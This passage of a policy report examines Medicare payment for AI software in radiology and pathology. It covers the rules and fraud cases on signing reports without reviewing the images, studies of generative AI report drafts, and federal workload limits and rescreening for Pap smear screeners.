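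The argument is sound but incomplete, and following it would spare Medicare a repeat of its experience with computer-aided detection (CAD). A practice that buys the software must still recover the cost, most directly by reading more scans in the same time. MedScout's report found that a shortage of radiologists is pushing hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity, not to replace radiologists.

The radiologist in the first section's invented example earns $3.26 a minute, so software that costs $1 a scan pays for itself once it saves about 18 seconds per scan. It might save that time by measuring nodules and filling in the report, which would leave the radiologist's search of the image unchanged. It might also save time because the radiologist stops searching areas the software hasn't marked, and the practice's accounts wouldn't show which of the two had happened.

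When CAD had a separate fee, a practice was paid just for running the software. Without one, a practice benefits only if the software saves time, brings in follow-up work or prevents costly mistakes. Time savings are by far the easiest of these benefits to see. Neither arrangement rewards a radiologist for checking the software's marks and rejecting the wrong ones.

### The "Software as a Medical Service" proposal

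By 2026, Medicare's payments for software in hospital outpatient departments had become inconsistent. Medicare sorts most outpatient services into groups of similar treatments with similar costs, and pays one rate for each group. This works tolerably for scans, because each one uses staff time, supplies and part of a machine's life. It suits software less well, because an algorithm may cost a great deal to develop but almost nothing to run once more. Hospitals also acquire software through subscriptions, licences or per-use charges, so their bills are a poor guide to its cost.

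The 2027 CPT edition adds 299 codes, ten of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). CMS had already asked for advice on paying for software in its 2026 rule (HFMA, 2025, *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary*).

In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim policy for 2027. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, sets out its four parts:

- CMS would rename the category "Software as a Medical Service", or SaMS, to avoid confusion with ordinary cloud software, and would place 36 billing codes in it.
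- It would move 21 of those codes from ordinary payment groups to new technology groups, at roughly their 2026 rates. New technology groups bring together services of similar cost, whether or not the services resemble each other medically.
- It would move ten codes for software analyses of laboratory tests from the laboratory fee schedule to the same new technology groups.
- It would create a status indicator, "O1", to mark the services on claims. A status indicator is a short label that tells Medicare's payment system how to treat a code.

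CMS's legal basis for moving the laboratory codes is that the software does not need a certified laboratory to run it. CMS therefore regards the analysis as an "other diagnostic test" rather than a laboratory test, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026). The original test on the patient's sample would still need a certified laboratory. Under the change, Medicare would treat software that reads a scan and software that reads a laboratory result the same way, since it would be paying for the algorithm's work in both cases.

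CMS proposed no change for software codes that it does not pay separately. It also proposed no change for codes that it pays separately only in certain circumstances, because moving them might disrupt patients' access. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) called the whole policy a "structured holding pen". That is a reasonable description, because the policy would keep payments fairly steady while CMS collects claims and looks for a lasting method.

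CMS was also worried about claims with several software charges. Under O1 as proposed, Medicare would pay each charge in full. CMS asked whether it should instead use the rules of another indicator, "T", under which Medicare usually pays half the normal rate for all but the most expensive procedure on a claim. If a hospital ran two analyses on the same heart scan at $950.50 each, Medicare would pay $1,901 under O1 but about $1,426 under T.

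The case for the discount is that a hospital can run one scan through any number of programs at little extra cost, so if it profits from each analysis, it has a reason to order more of them. A discount would weaken that incentive. It would also apply to useful second analyses, such as an independent analysis of the same artery that contradicts the first and so gives a doctor an inexpensive warning to look again.

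None of the proposal's four parts would make the hospital's payment depend on what a doctor did with the software's result. The O1 label would let CMS count how often hospitals bill for software, but not how often doctors reject its output. If CMS builds its permanent method on those claims alone, it will have plenty of data on use and cost but none on whether doctors check the output.

### The final rules of November 2026

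CMS issued its final outpatient and physician rules for 2027 in early November. According to Muoio (2026), the outpatient rule raised hospital rates by less than CMS had proposed and largely kept the major policies that the industry opposed, though it moderated them. It is unclear whether the software plan survived in its July form. Addendum B of the final rule lists the status indicator and payment rate of each code, and an O1 beside code 75577 would mean that CMS had adopted the new label.

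The old arrangement applies until December 31, 2026 in any case, under which Medicare pays for some software through ordinary payment groups, some through new technology groups and some through the laboratory fee schedule. The add-on payment for Aidoc's product falls under a separate inpatient rule and is already in force.

The physician rule cut doctors' pay by more than CMS had proposed in July (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*). Doctors in certain advanced payment models lose slightly less than others. Their conversion factor falls by 1.83% to $32.95 (Kent, *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*).

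The same rule contains a discount much like the one CMS suggested for software. When a doctor bills an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two. CMS says the fee for the procedure already covers part of the work. The discount has nothing to do with AI, but it shows that CMS is willing to cut payment when it suspects that two charges cover the same work.

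### Does the efficiency adjustment make doctors read faster?

CMS based the efficiency adjustment, its 2.5% cut in work units for 2026, on five years of productivity growth in the wider economy, not on how much time AI saves in radiology. It reasoned that doctors also become faster with practice and better equipment while their fees stay the same. The cut is therefore the same for radiologists with the latest software and those with none. CMS planned to repeat the adjustment every three years, which would make the next cut due in 2029.

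The immediate effect of the lower fees is small, though critics fear they press doctors to read faster. The law requires CMS to offset large changes in work units, so CMS raised the conversion factor by 0.49% to return the money to doctors as a group, as the American Society of Hematology notes. After that increase, the net loss on the hypothetical $9.79 reading is about 12 cents. To earn as much per hour as before, a radiologist would need to save about two seconds on a three-minute reading. The fall in the conversion factor for 2027 costs the radiologist roughly twice as much.

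The pressure is greater for doctors whose employers pay them by the work unit or set targets in work units, a common arrangement in American medicine. They lose the full 2.5% unless the employer adjusts the contract, and would have to save four or five seconds on each reading to make it up. If CMS repeated the cut every three years, the work units would be about 12% lower after the fifth cut in 2038, and the same doctor would need to save 21 seconds on each reading. That is enough to shorten a search of the image, though better software might by then have saved as much time on dictation.

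Economic theory does not clearly support the critics either. A doctor who wants to keep a certain income will read more scans if the fee falls. But a lower fee also means the doctor loses less income by spending another minute on a scan, which favours slower reading. Which effect is stronger depends on the doctor, and even more on whether the employer has fixed the number of scans per shift.

There is a good case for lowering fees when software saves time, since Medicare bases them on the resources a service typically takes. If software shortens the hypothetical reading from three minutes to two and the fee stays at $9.79, the radiologist's income rises from $196 to $294 an hour without any improvement for the patient. Patients usually pay a fifth of the fee. And because CMS has to balance its fee changes against each other, an inflated fee for imaging comes partly at the expense of doctors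 whose work software has not made faster.

An inflated fee may not encourage careful review. At $294 an hour, an extra minute of checking costs the radiologist $4.89 in lost income, up from $3.26 before the software. Under the first section's assumptions about lawsuits, this raises the error rate at which the extra minute pays for itself from 0.36% to 0.54%. If CMS cut the work units by a third to match the time saved, the fee would fall to $7.61 and the break-even error rate to 0.42%. On this calculation, careful reading is more worthwhile at the lower fee.

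The weakness in basing the fee on the time a reading typically takes is that the typical reading may be inadequate. If radiologists saved the minute on typing and measuring, patients lose nothing when CMS stops paying for it. But if they saved it by no longer searching the image properly, CMS would be basing the fee on the time an inadequate check takes. A radiologist who still took three minutes would then earn $152 an hour, while a colleague who took two would earn $228. The fee would not have caused the first shortcut, but it would penalise radiologists who refused to take it. A survey of reading times would not show which had happened, so CMS would also need to know whether radiologists still caught the software's errors at the faster pace.

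Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by comparing how long radiologists spend on similar scans, and how often they overrule the software, under different fees. The adjustment makes this difficult because it lowered fees for nearly all imaging on the same day. Comparing Medicare patients with patients whose private insurers did not copy the cut would avoid that problem, but a radiologist working through a list of scans usually has no reason to look up who is paying for each one. If fees do change how long radiologists look, they probably do so more through the targets and staffing levels that employers set for the whole list than from scan to scan.

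## Signing reports that someone or something else drafted

Radiologists were signing reports drafted by other people long before software could draft them. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) often reads the scan first and writes the report, and a senior doctor, whom Medicare calls the teaching physician, then approves it. Medicare already pays the hospital for the resident's work, so it had to decide what the teaching physician must do to earn a separate fee. The rule it set comes closer than most American billing rules to defining genuine review.

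### The rule for teaching hospitals

Under 42 CFR 415.180, Medicare pays for an interpretation that a physician other than a resident has "performed or reviewed", according to the eCFR. The regulation does not define "reviewed". A paragraph that once required documentation for every reading is now blank. The regulation now requires documentation of the extent of the senior doctor's participation, mentioned in the first section, only when that doctor takes part by video at a training site outside a metropolitan area.

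The claims manual wording in CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011) requires a teaching physician who approves a resident's signed interpretation to indicate that they personally reviewed both the image and the interpretation. They must also either agree with the findings or edit them. Medicare does not pay a teaching physician who only countersigns. If the teaching physician's signature is the only one on the report, Medicare assumes they read the image personally.

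Whoever files the claim adds a two-letter code, the GC modifier, which certifies that the teaching physician complied with these rules. If the physician skipped a required step, that certification is a false statement to the government.

CMS is stricter about some other services. When a resident passes a camera into a patient's body, the teaching physician must be present for the entire viewing, and watching on a monitor in another room does not count. For hospital and office visits, the manual lists notes that are inadequate to support payment, such as a signed "Seen and agree", because an auditor could not tell whether the teaching physician had evaluated the patient. In radiology, one sentence saying that the physician reviewed the image is enough. The rules differ because a scan can be examined just as well an hour later, but the proof of review in radiology is therefore a sentence the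 reviewer writes.

### What a signature attests

Medicare's general signature requirements, set out in the Program Integrity Manual that its auditors use, mostly concern who signed. The person responsible for a service must sign the record by hand or electronically. A doctor whose signature is illegible can supply a log that matches it to a name, and one who forgot to sign can usually add a signed statement confirming authorship. Auditors reject signatures made with a rubber stamp unless a disability prevents the doctor from signing. An electronic signature can meet these requirements even if the doctor adds it two seconds after the draft appears.

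The claim for payment makes a stronger statement than the signature on the report, which identifies who answers for its contents. On the standard claim form, the doctor certifies that the services were "personally furnished by me", according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* in a 2024 radiology case. A report that nobody read can therefore have a valid signature and still lead to a false claim.

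### The teaching-hospital audits of the 1990s

In December 1995 the University of Pennsylvania's medical practice agreed to pay about $30 million to settle federal allegations about its Medicare bills. Auditors had found that the practice billed for residents' work without adequate evidence that senior doctors were personally involved, and for more complex services than the records supported. The government published the current teaching-hospital regulations that month. In 1996 the health department's inspector general extended the audits to teaching hospitals across the country, and Thomas Jefferson University settled for about $12 million.

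Medical schools objected that the government was punishing them under standards that its own contractors had explained badly and applied inconsistently. The complaint had some merit. In 1997 the health department agreed to audit only where contractors had given doctors clear guidance about the earlier rules.

The audits covered all kinds of medical care, not mainly radiology. They checked what was in the chart, so a senior doctor who had examined the patient but written nothing failed, while one who had examined nobody could pass by writing the right sentence. The cheapest way for hospitals to protect themselves was to make sure the sentence was always there. The threat has lasted: *Teaching Physician Supervision* (Hill, Safdar and colleagues, 2021) still warns academic radiologists of "considerable consequences for noncompliance" and advises them on documentation. It is unknown whether the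 audits made senior doctors look at more images.

### The prosecution of Rajashakher Reddy

Investigators had better evidence against Rajashakher Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist, because the computer system he used recorded who opened each image. His company read scans remotely for hospitals in the Southeast that lacked full-time radiologists. From May 2007 to January 2008, he had technicians called radiology practice assistants, who were not doctors, examine the images and write the reports. He then signed the reports or had employees sign them using his password.

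According to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Even if every viewing was for a different report, Reddy signed more than 91% of the reports without opening the images. Prosecutors also produced dozens of reports that Reddy had supposedly signed while on flights without internet access.

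When the government demanded the access records, Reddy told employees to destroy them and create false ones showing that Reddy had viewed the images. On July 7, 2011, a jury convicted Reddy of 31 counts of fraud and one of obstructing the investigation, and acquitted Reddy of five other fraud counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011). In December, a judge sentenced Reddy to four and a half years in prison, a $15,000 fine and $919,000 in restitution.

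The motive was financial, since an assistant cost a fraction of what a radiologist did. The indictment covered about 40,000 reports, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges*. The trade publication DOTmed put the company's income from the fraudulent reports at over $1.5 million. If both figures describe the same reports, the company received about $38 for each.

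The company had called the matter an administrative issue that did not affect patient care. Prosecutors did not need to prove that it did, because the fraud was selling hospitals a radiologist's reading that no radiologist had made, even if the draft was accurate. A malpractice claim, by contrast, requires an injured patient.

Patients can die when no physician checks a report. In a later case against the owner of Alpha Diagnostics, a Maryland X-ray company, witnesses testified that two patients died after employees who were not physicians missed congestive heart failure on the patients' X-rays. According to the Department of Justice, the company had put doctors' copied or forged signatures on such reports. The owner received ten years in prison.

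Both cases involved blatant deception, so they are a poor guide to how the law treats a doctor who opens every image but barely looks at it. Prosecutors usually pursue less blatant conduct under a civil law.

### How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act lets the federal government recover money from people and companies that bill it dishonestly. Suppose a radiologist signs a draft without opening the scan, and the practice bills Medicare for the reading. The government would have to establish the following:

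1. **A claim.** The defendant submitted a claim for federal money or caused someone else to submit it. A radiologist can be liable even though a billing company sent the claim.
2. **Falsehood.** The claim was false or rested on a false record. Here, it describes a reading that did not take place.
3. **Knowledge.** The defendant knew of the falsehood, deliberately avoided learning of it or recklessly disregarded it. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not enough.
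4. **Materiality.** The falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court made this a demanding test in 2016, and a trivial breach of a billing rule does not meet it. A reading that nobody performed almost certainly would.

A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of at least $14,308 per false claim at the rate set in 2025. For a thousand unread reports billed at the first section's hypothetical fee of $9.79 each, the tripled loss is about $29,000 and the penalties are at least $14.3 million. Most defendants settle for far less.

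A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the complaint under seal, or secret, while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it does and recovers money, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. Whistleblowers matter for review because a colleague or manager can often see that a doctor is signing too fast, while Medicare sees only a normal claim.

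The False Claims Act also changes the reviewer's incentive to check. In the first section's formula, more accurate software weakened that incentive because a lawsuit required an error. Under the act, the software's error rate doesn't matter, since an unread report supports a false claim even if the draft was correct.

Suppose a radiologist signs in 30 seconds instead of reading for three minutes. At $3.26 a minute, the time saved is worth $8.15. If the only consequence is repaying double the fee, or $19.58, signing without reading is profitable unless the chance of having to pay exceeds about 42%. At the full statutory penalty, a chance of one in 1,760 makes it unprofitable. The deterrent depends heavily on whether the government demands near the full penalty and whether the person signing is the one who pays.

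### Rubber-stamped drafts from India

The closest precedent for AI drafts is a 2024 settlement with The Radiology Group, another Atlanta company that reads scans remotely, and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji. Contractors in India without US licences looked at the images and drafted reports. American radiologists were supposed to examine the images independently, correct the drafts and sign them.

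In the Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024), the company admitted that one of its radiologists, "Radiologist A", had repeatedly approved drafts without reviewing the relevant images. Radiologist A signed more than 100,000 reports between April 2013 and July 2019. A CT scan can contain from 50 to more than 1,000 images, but Radiologist A often approved a CT report in under 30 seconds and, in December 2017, approved one for a scan of the abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds.

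The company knew something was wrong. It began tracking reading times in 2017, found Radiologist A's times "notably short" and in October asked for "more realistic" ones. The 16-second approval came two months later. Clients also complained repeatedly that Radiologist A had failed to mark urgent findings as critical, a step the contractors in India could not perform. The government further alleged that, by the company's own figures, some radiologists signed over 10,000 reports in a month. At 10,000 reports, a radiologist working 22 eight-hour days would have about 63 seconds for each.

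The company's former director of operations and a former contract radiologist filed the whistleblower complaint in April 2019. Nearly five years later, the company and Lalaji agreed to pay $3.1 million, about $2.68 million of it to the federal government. Half of the federal share was restitution, so they paid double the agreed loss rather than triple. The settlement also covered claims that named the wrong doctor and readings by a radiologist in Britain. It does not list a separate amount for the rubber-stamping.

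Radiologist A was not a defendant, and the government believed that this doctor had left the country. The financial penalty therefore fell on the employer. That may be sensible, because the employer decides how many scans each radiologist must read, but it weakens the deterrent for an individual radiologist paid by volume. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that the settlement also left open whether any patients had been misdiagnosed.

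### Drafts written by generative AI

Generative AI can now do the contractors' part of this work in seconds. The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system with 12 hospitals. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, June 2025) studied a model used there to draft reports on plain X-rays of any part of the body. The model works from the new images, an earlier examination for comparison and basic clinical details. A draft typically took three seconds and appeared in the radiologist's usual reporting software for editing.

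The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists completed using a draft from the model to 11,980 that the same radiologists had completed before they had it. The average time fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The uncertainty was wide, with a range of about 8 to 51 seconds for the saving, but a comparison group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the period. At $3.26 a minute, the average saving is worth about $1.60 a reading to a radiologist whose fee stays the same.

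An average of 160 seconds is very different from Radiologist A's pace. The radiologists also replaced, added or deleted words amounting to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. Much of this editing could have been stylistic, but it suggests that they were at least reading the text. It is unclear whether the 29 seconds came from dictation or from searching the image.

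The researchers looked for errors in the signed reports in two ways:

- They counted the addenda that radiologists issued to correct a report after signing it. There were 17 with the model and 16 without it, or about 0.14% in each group.
- They had other radiologists grade 800 reports without knowing which ones had begun as AI drafts. The graders found no significant difference in accuracy.

This is reassuring about large effects but not small ones. Radiologists add a correction only if somebody notices the mistake, and a missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year. The graded sample was also small for detecting a change in rare errors. If AI drafts doubled the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, graders would expect to find about four in one group of 400 and eight in the other, but chance could easily produce that difference. The study was not randomised, and several of its authors have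 applied for patents.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers used the drafts to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and can collapse a lung. Radiologists had reported 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for an urgent alert, and the system flagged 24 of them. The drafts for the other nine said there was no significant pneumothorax, though the radiologists had described eight of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain. Anyone who signed those nine drafts without reading them would have missed a condition that the radiologist thought worth a call to the patient's doctors.

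Newer work has extended AI drafting to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Carey's preview of a December 2025 conference talk, reports that the Northwestern group examined 52,230 CT studies, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, and found that AI drafts raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter. Radiologists are probably more tempted to trust a draft for CT than for X-rays, because searching hundreds of images takes much longer than reading a paragraph about them.

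In a reader study of a different model, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. The model's drafts saved them an average of 14 seconds per image and raised their sensitivity for certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Drafts can therefore help radiologists notice more, though radiologists may look more carefully in a study than during routine work.

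### Do existing rules already require a look at the image?

A radiologist who bills Medicare for a reading very probably has to review the images as well as the draft. Medicare pays radiologists for an "identifiable, direct, and discrete" service to a patient, and the regulation's examples include the interpretation of X-ray plates (eCFR). Approving a written draft does not amount to interpreting the X-ray. The claims manual's distinction between a paid interpretation and an unpaid review supports this conclusion, as does the certification on the claim form. The Radiology Group also admitted knowing that it could not bill unless a US radiologist had reviewed both the images and the draft. Lawyers at Reed Smith concluded from the settlement that billing for interpretations that a radiologist has merely "signed off on" could attract scrutiny under the False Claims Act.

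A defence lawyer could still point out that the explicit duty to review both image and draft is in a rule about residents, not software. The lawyer could also note that a settlement records what one company admitted and does not bind other courts. And the contractors in India were doing work that American law reserved for licensed doctors, whereas a hospital may lawfully use software to prepare a draft. These arguments might protect a radiologist who relied on the software for part of the reading, such as a measurement, but would do little for one who never opened the scan.

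It is harder to say how much review the rules require. The Radiology Group settlement refers in one paragraph to reviewing "the relevant images" and in another to reviewing "all of the images". For a CT scan with 1,000 images, the difference could be several minutes of work. No Medicare rule sets a minimum time or number of images, and any such minimum would be wrong for many patients.

AI drafts can also be harder to detect than residents' drafts. A resident signs the report, so an auditor knows that the resident drafted it and can look for the teaching physician's statement. An AI draft may go out under only the radiologist's name. By the logic of the teaching rule, Medicare would then assume that the radiologist had done the whole reading personally.

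CMS could require a similar statement for AI drafts, but software could insert that too. Medicare's contractors have already faced this problem with macros, stock phrases that a doctor inserts with a keystroke. Under Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from one such contractor, a record is insufficient if the resident and the teaching physician both use only macros. One of them must add details specific to the patient. That test was reasonable when only a person could supply those details. Generative AI writes patient-specific text for every scan, so a report could now appear to pass even if no human wrote any of it.

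### What an auditor could prove from viewing logs

Adding a stock phrase to a report is easier than producing a viewing log that suggests the signer checked the images. These logs typically record which account opened an image and when, and some systems also record how the user moved through the scan. Their value as evidence depends on the pattern of viewing they show.

| What the log records | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
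|---|---|---|
| The signer's account never opened the scan | The signer did not read it on that system | Whether the signer viewed it elsewhere or under another login |
| The account opened the scan only after signing | The signature came before the look | Whether the signer had already seen the scan with a colleague |
| The account displayed a 500-image CT scan for ten seconds | Nobody could have examined the whole scan | Whether the few images displayed were the relevant ones |
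| The account displayed the scan for three minutes and moved through all of it | Somebody had the opportunity to examine it | Whether that person was the signer, and was paying attention |

One entry in the first three rows could have an innocent explanation, but several thousand would be much harder to explain. A doctor who continued after a warning would struggle to deny recklessness. Auditors would also have to check that the log was genuine. Reddy's employees signed with Reddy's password and later fabricated access records, so a log is more convincing if the hospital or an outside company keeps a copy that the reading practice cannot alter.

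Employers have reasons both to keep such logs and to avoid keeping them. The Radiology Group tracked reading times as a sensible safety measure, but the results became some of the best evidence that it knew about the problem. A company that never measured reading times would have no figures for a whistleblower to find. The law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving that a company chose not to look is harder than producing its own warning to a doctor.

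The main objection to relying on logs, which is right for any single report, is that a radiologist can open an image without examining it. They can scroll through a chest CT while reading the draft, agree with every sentence and leave a log that looks exactly like one from a careful reading. Logs can therefore identify radiologists who never opened the images, but identifying those who opened them without searching for abnormalities would require knowing how many of the wrong drafts they had corrected.

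## Pathology: slide limits, compulsory rescreening and new billing codes

American laboratories that screen Pap smears for cervical cancer must recheck a sample of their staff's negative results for missed abnormalities. Federal law also limits how many slides one person may examine in a day, whereas radiologists have no such limit on scans.

### The Pap mills of the 1980s

A doctor or nurse takes cells from the patient's cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist (a technician who specialises in examining cells) then searches hundreds of thousands of cells under a microscope for a handful that might indicate cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. If the cytotechnologist suspects an abnormality, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) examines the slide too. Otherwise, the laboratory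 can report a negative result without any doctor having looked at the slide. Most abnormalities that the cytotechnologist misses therefore stay hidden at least until the patient's next test.

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled that laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. California already barred laboratories from requiring a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day, but cytotechnologists could volunteer to read more. Many laboratories got around the limit by paying per slide, which rewarded those who volunteered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*.

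Federal inspectors later randomly sampled 1,200 specimens from Central Pathology Services, Southern California's largest Pap smear laboratory, which processed about 2,600 a day. They concluded that the laboratory had misread 45 of the 1,200, or nearly 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decertifies Pap Smear Lab*. Medicare and California's Medicaid programme stopped paying for its Pap smears, and the laboratory said it would appeal. The 45 errors included false alarms as well as missed cancers, and the sample could not show how many came from haste.

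### What the 1988 law requires

Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. The detailed cytology rules are in 42 CFR 493.1274, part of the federal *Laboratory Requirements*. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the limit follows the person, so a second job at another laboratory does not bring a second allowance. The 100 slides must take at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes each. For anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours, the limit shrinks in proportion:

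maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore examine up to 50 slides. Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. The regulation does not mention pay, so a cytotechnologist on piece rates can still earn more by working faster, up to the limit.

The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor must consider the results of second readings of the screener's negative slides, and how often the supervisor agreed with the screener's abnormal findings. The personal limits seem to have had little effect. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in Paxton's article that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum limit. Bredt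 had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going too fast, partly because the record forms made it hard to take hours into account. When federal inspectors find that someone has exceeded a limit, even by one slide, the laboratory must rescreen every slide the person read that day.

The second readings come from compulsory rescreening. Before reporting results, the laboratory must have a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists have called negative. The sample must be random but include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. A pathologist who works alone and does the screening is exempt, Moriarty said, because the second reader would be the same person. New York State, however, requires a way of verifying such a pathologist's negative cases, for example by exchanging slides with a colleague.

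Rescreening 10% of negatives corrects few errors. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, cite an estimate that a second reader finds only 30% of the abnormalities the first one missed. If so, a 10% random sample catches about 3% of all misses.

Compulsory rescreening is mainly useful as a rough measurement. When colleagues re-read every slide in the same study, they found 11 misses among about 2,500 slides that three cytotechnologists had called negative at their normal speed. At that rate, a cytotechnologist who reads 80 slides a day would have about 860 slides rescreened in six months, and the second reader would find about four misses. If a colleague missed twice as often, the second reader would find about eight. With numbers this small, chance could easily hide the difference.

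Laboratories must also recheck slides where misses are more likely, whether or not anyone sues. When a patient is found to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory must re-examine all the negative slides it still has from that patient's previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects current care, it must tell the patient's doctor.

The law also requires a pathologist to confirm every abnormality that a cytotechnologist finds. Since January 1999, Medicare has paid separately for a pathologist to read an outpatient's Pap smear when the cytotechnologist suspects an abnormality, even if the pathologist decides there is none, according to the College of American Pathologists (1999). The pathologist earns the same for overruling the cytotechnologist as for agreeing. By contrast, a radiologist who re-reads an emergency X-ray usually gets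 paid only for finding an important difference from the first reading.

Everyone who screens Pap smears must pass an individual proficiency test each year. The standard test has ten slides and a pass mark of 90%. If each slide counted as right or wrong, a screener who classified 80% of such slides correctly would still pass about 38% of the time. The slides are also unusually clear, because a fair test needs slides on which experts agree. Moriarty, an experienced pathologist, thought that the test had mainly made people better at taking it, and that workload limits had done much more for quality. This opinion would be hard to confirm, because the limits arrived together with rescreening and stricter inspection. According to the CDC, regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health between 1992 and 1994.

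### Counting slides when a machine selects the fields

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. It chooses them by features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist may call the slide negative without searching the rest. If any looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist must search the whole slide, a step called a full manual review. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008. It selects ten fields.

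The FDA at first allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. In July 2010 the agency settled the matter in the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist examines only the selected fields, as one if they search the whole slide without the machine's selection, and as one and a half if they do both. The total may not exceed 100. One of the agency's examples is a cytotechnologist who uses both methods on the same day:

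| Type of review | Slides | Each counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smear, searched by eye | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slide, searched by eye | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Whole day | 115 | | 95 |

The cytotechnologist has handled 115 slides but is within the limit if the screening took eight hours. If it took seven, the limit was 87.5 and the day's work exceeded it.

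The method roughly reflects the time each kind of review takes. But suspecting an abnormality raises a slide's count from 0.5 to 1.5, which uses up the allowance for two more fields-only slides. In a laboratory that wrongly treats the ceiling as a target, a cytotechnologist who is behind therefore has a reason to decide that a doubtful field is normal. Bredt said that some in the profession wanted to count a slide with a suspected abnormality as 1, which would weaken this incentive but also let people handle more slides in a day.

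### What happens when screeners speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how fast people could work with the ThinPrep system at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three cytotechnologists screened 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, they tried to meet a target about 15% above that faster pace. The researchers told them the target was not a quota.

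Average output rose from about 88 to 118 slides a day, counting every slide as one, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The share of slides that received a full manual review fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. Misses that colleagues found on rescreening rose from 11 to 21, or from 3.8% to 7.0% of the number of abnormal findings. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

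The paper also reports that the share of slides the cytotechnologists called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, but its tables give two other values for the second figure. The counts for the three individuals add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, while the combined table lists 300, or 9.7%. A fall to 8.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall to 9.7% easily could be.

In interviews afterwards, the cytotechnologists said they had set themselves quotas anyway, and two had used a timer to keep pace. The laboratory normally encouraged them to glance outside the machine's fields, but they stopped doing so and ignored subtle signs that would usually have led them to search the whole slide. They said they had thought less about patient care and felt guilty about it. Nobody had paid them more to work this way. The study covered only three people, and knowing that colleagues would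 re-read every slide may have made them less careful.

In a similar study described by Elsheikh (2015), three cytotechnologists using FocalPoint also missed more when they screened over 100 slides a day. A review of ThinPrep studies found that the system helped cytotechnologists detect more high-grade lesions at 60 to 103 slides a day but not at higher workloads. The exact threshold is uncertain because the studies came from different laboratories.

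The original limit of 200 had a weak basis. The highest average in the trial behind it was 230 slides a day, but the manufacturer had extrapolated that figure to an eight-hour day with no allowance for fatigue. The person had actually screened around 130 slides a day, in about four and a half hours.

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, with no more than seven hours of screening. If a fifth of slides need a full manual review after the fields are checked, a count of 70 equals 100 actual slides. With the same mix, the legal ceiling allows about 143, well above the 118 at which the Indianapolis cytotechnologists were cutting corners. The American Society for Clinical Pathology endorsed the 70-slide average, as Birdsong (2012) said in *Statement before the Clinical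 Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee*. Elsheikh led the Indianapolis study and also presented the task force's advice, so the two are not fully independent.

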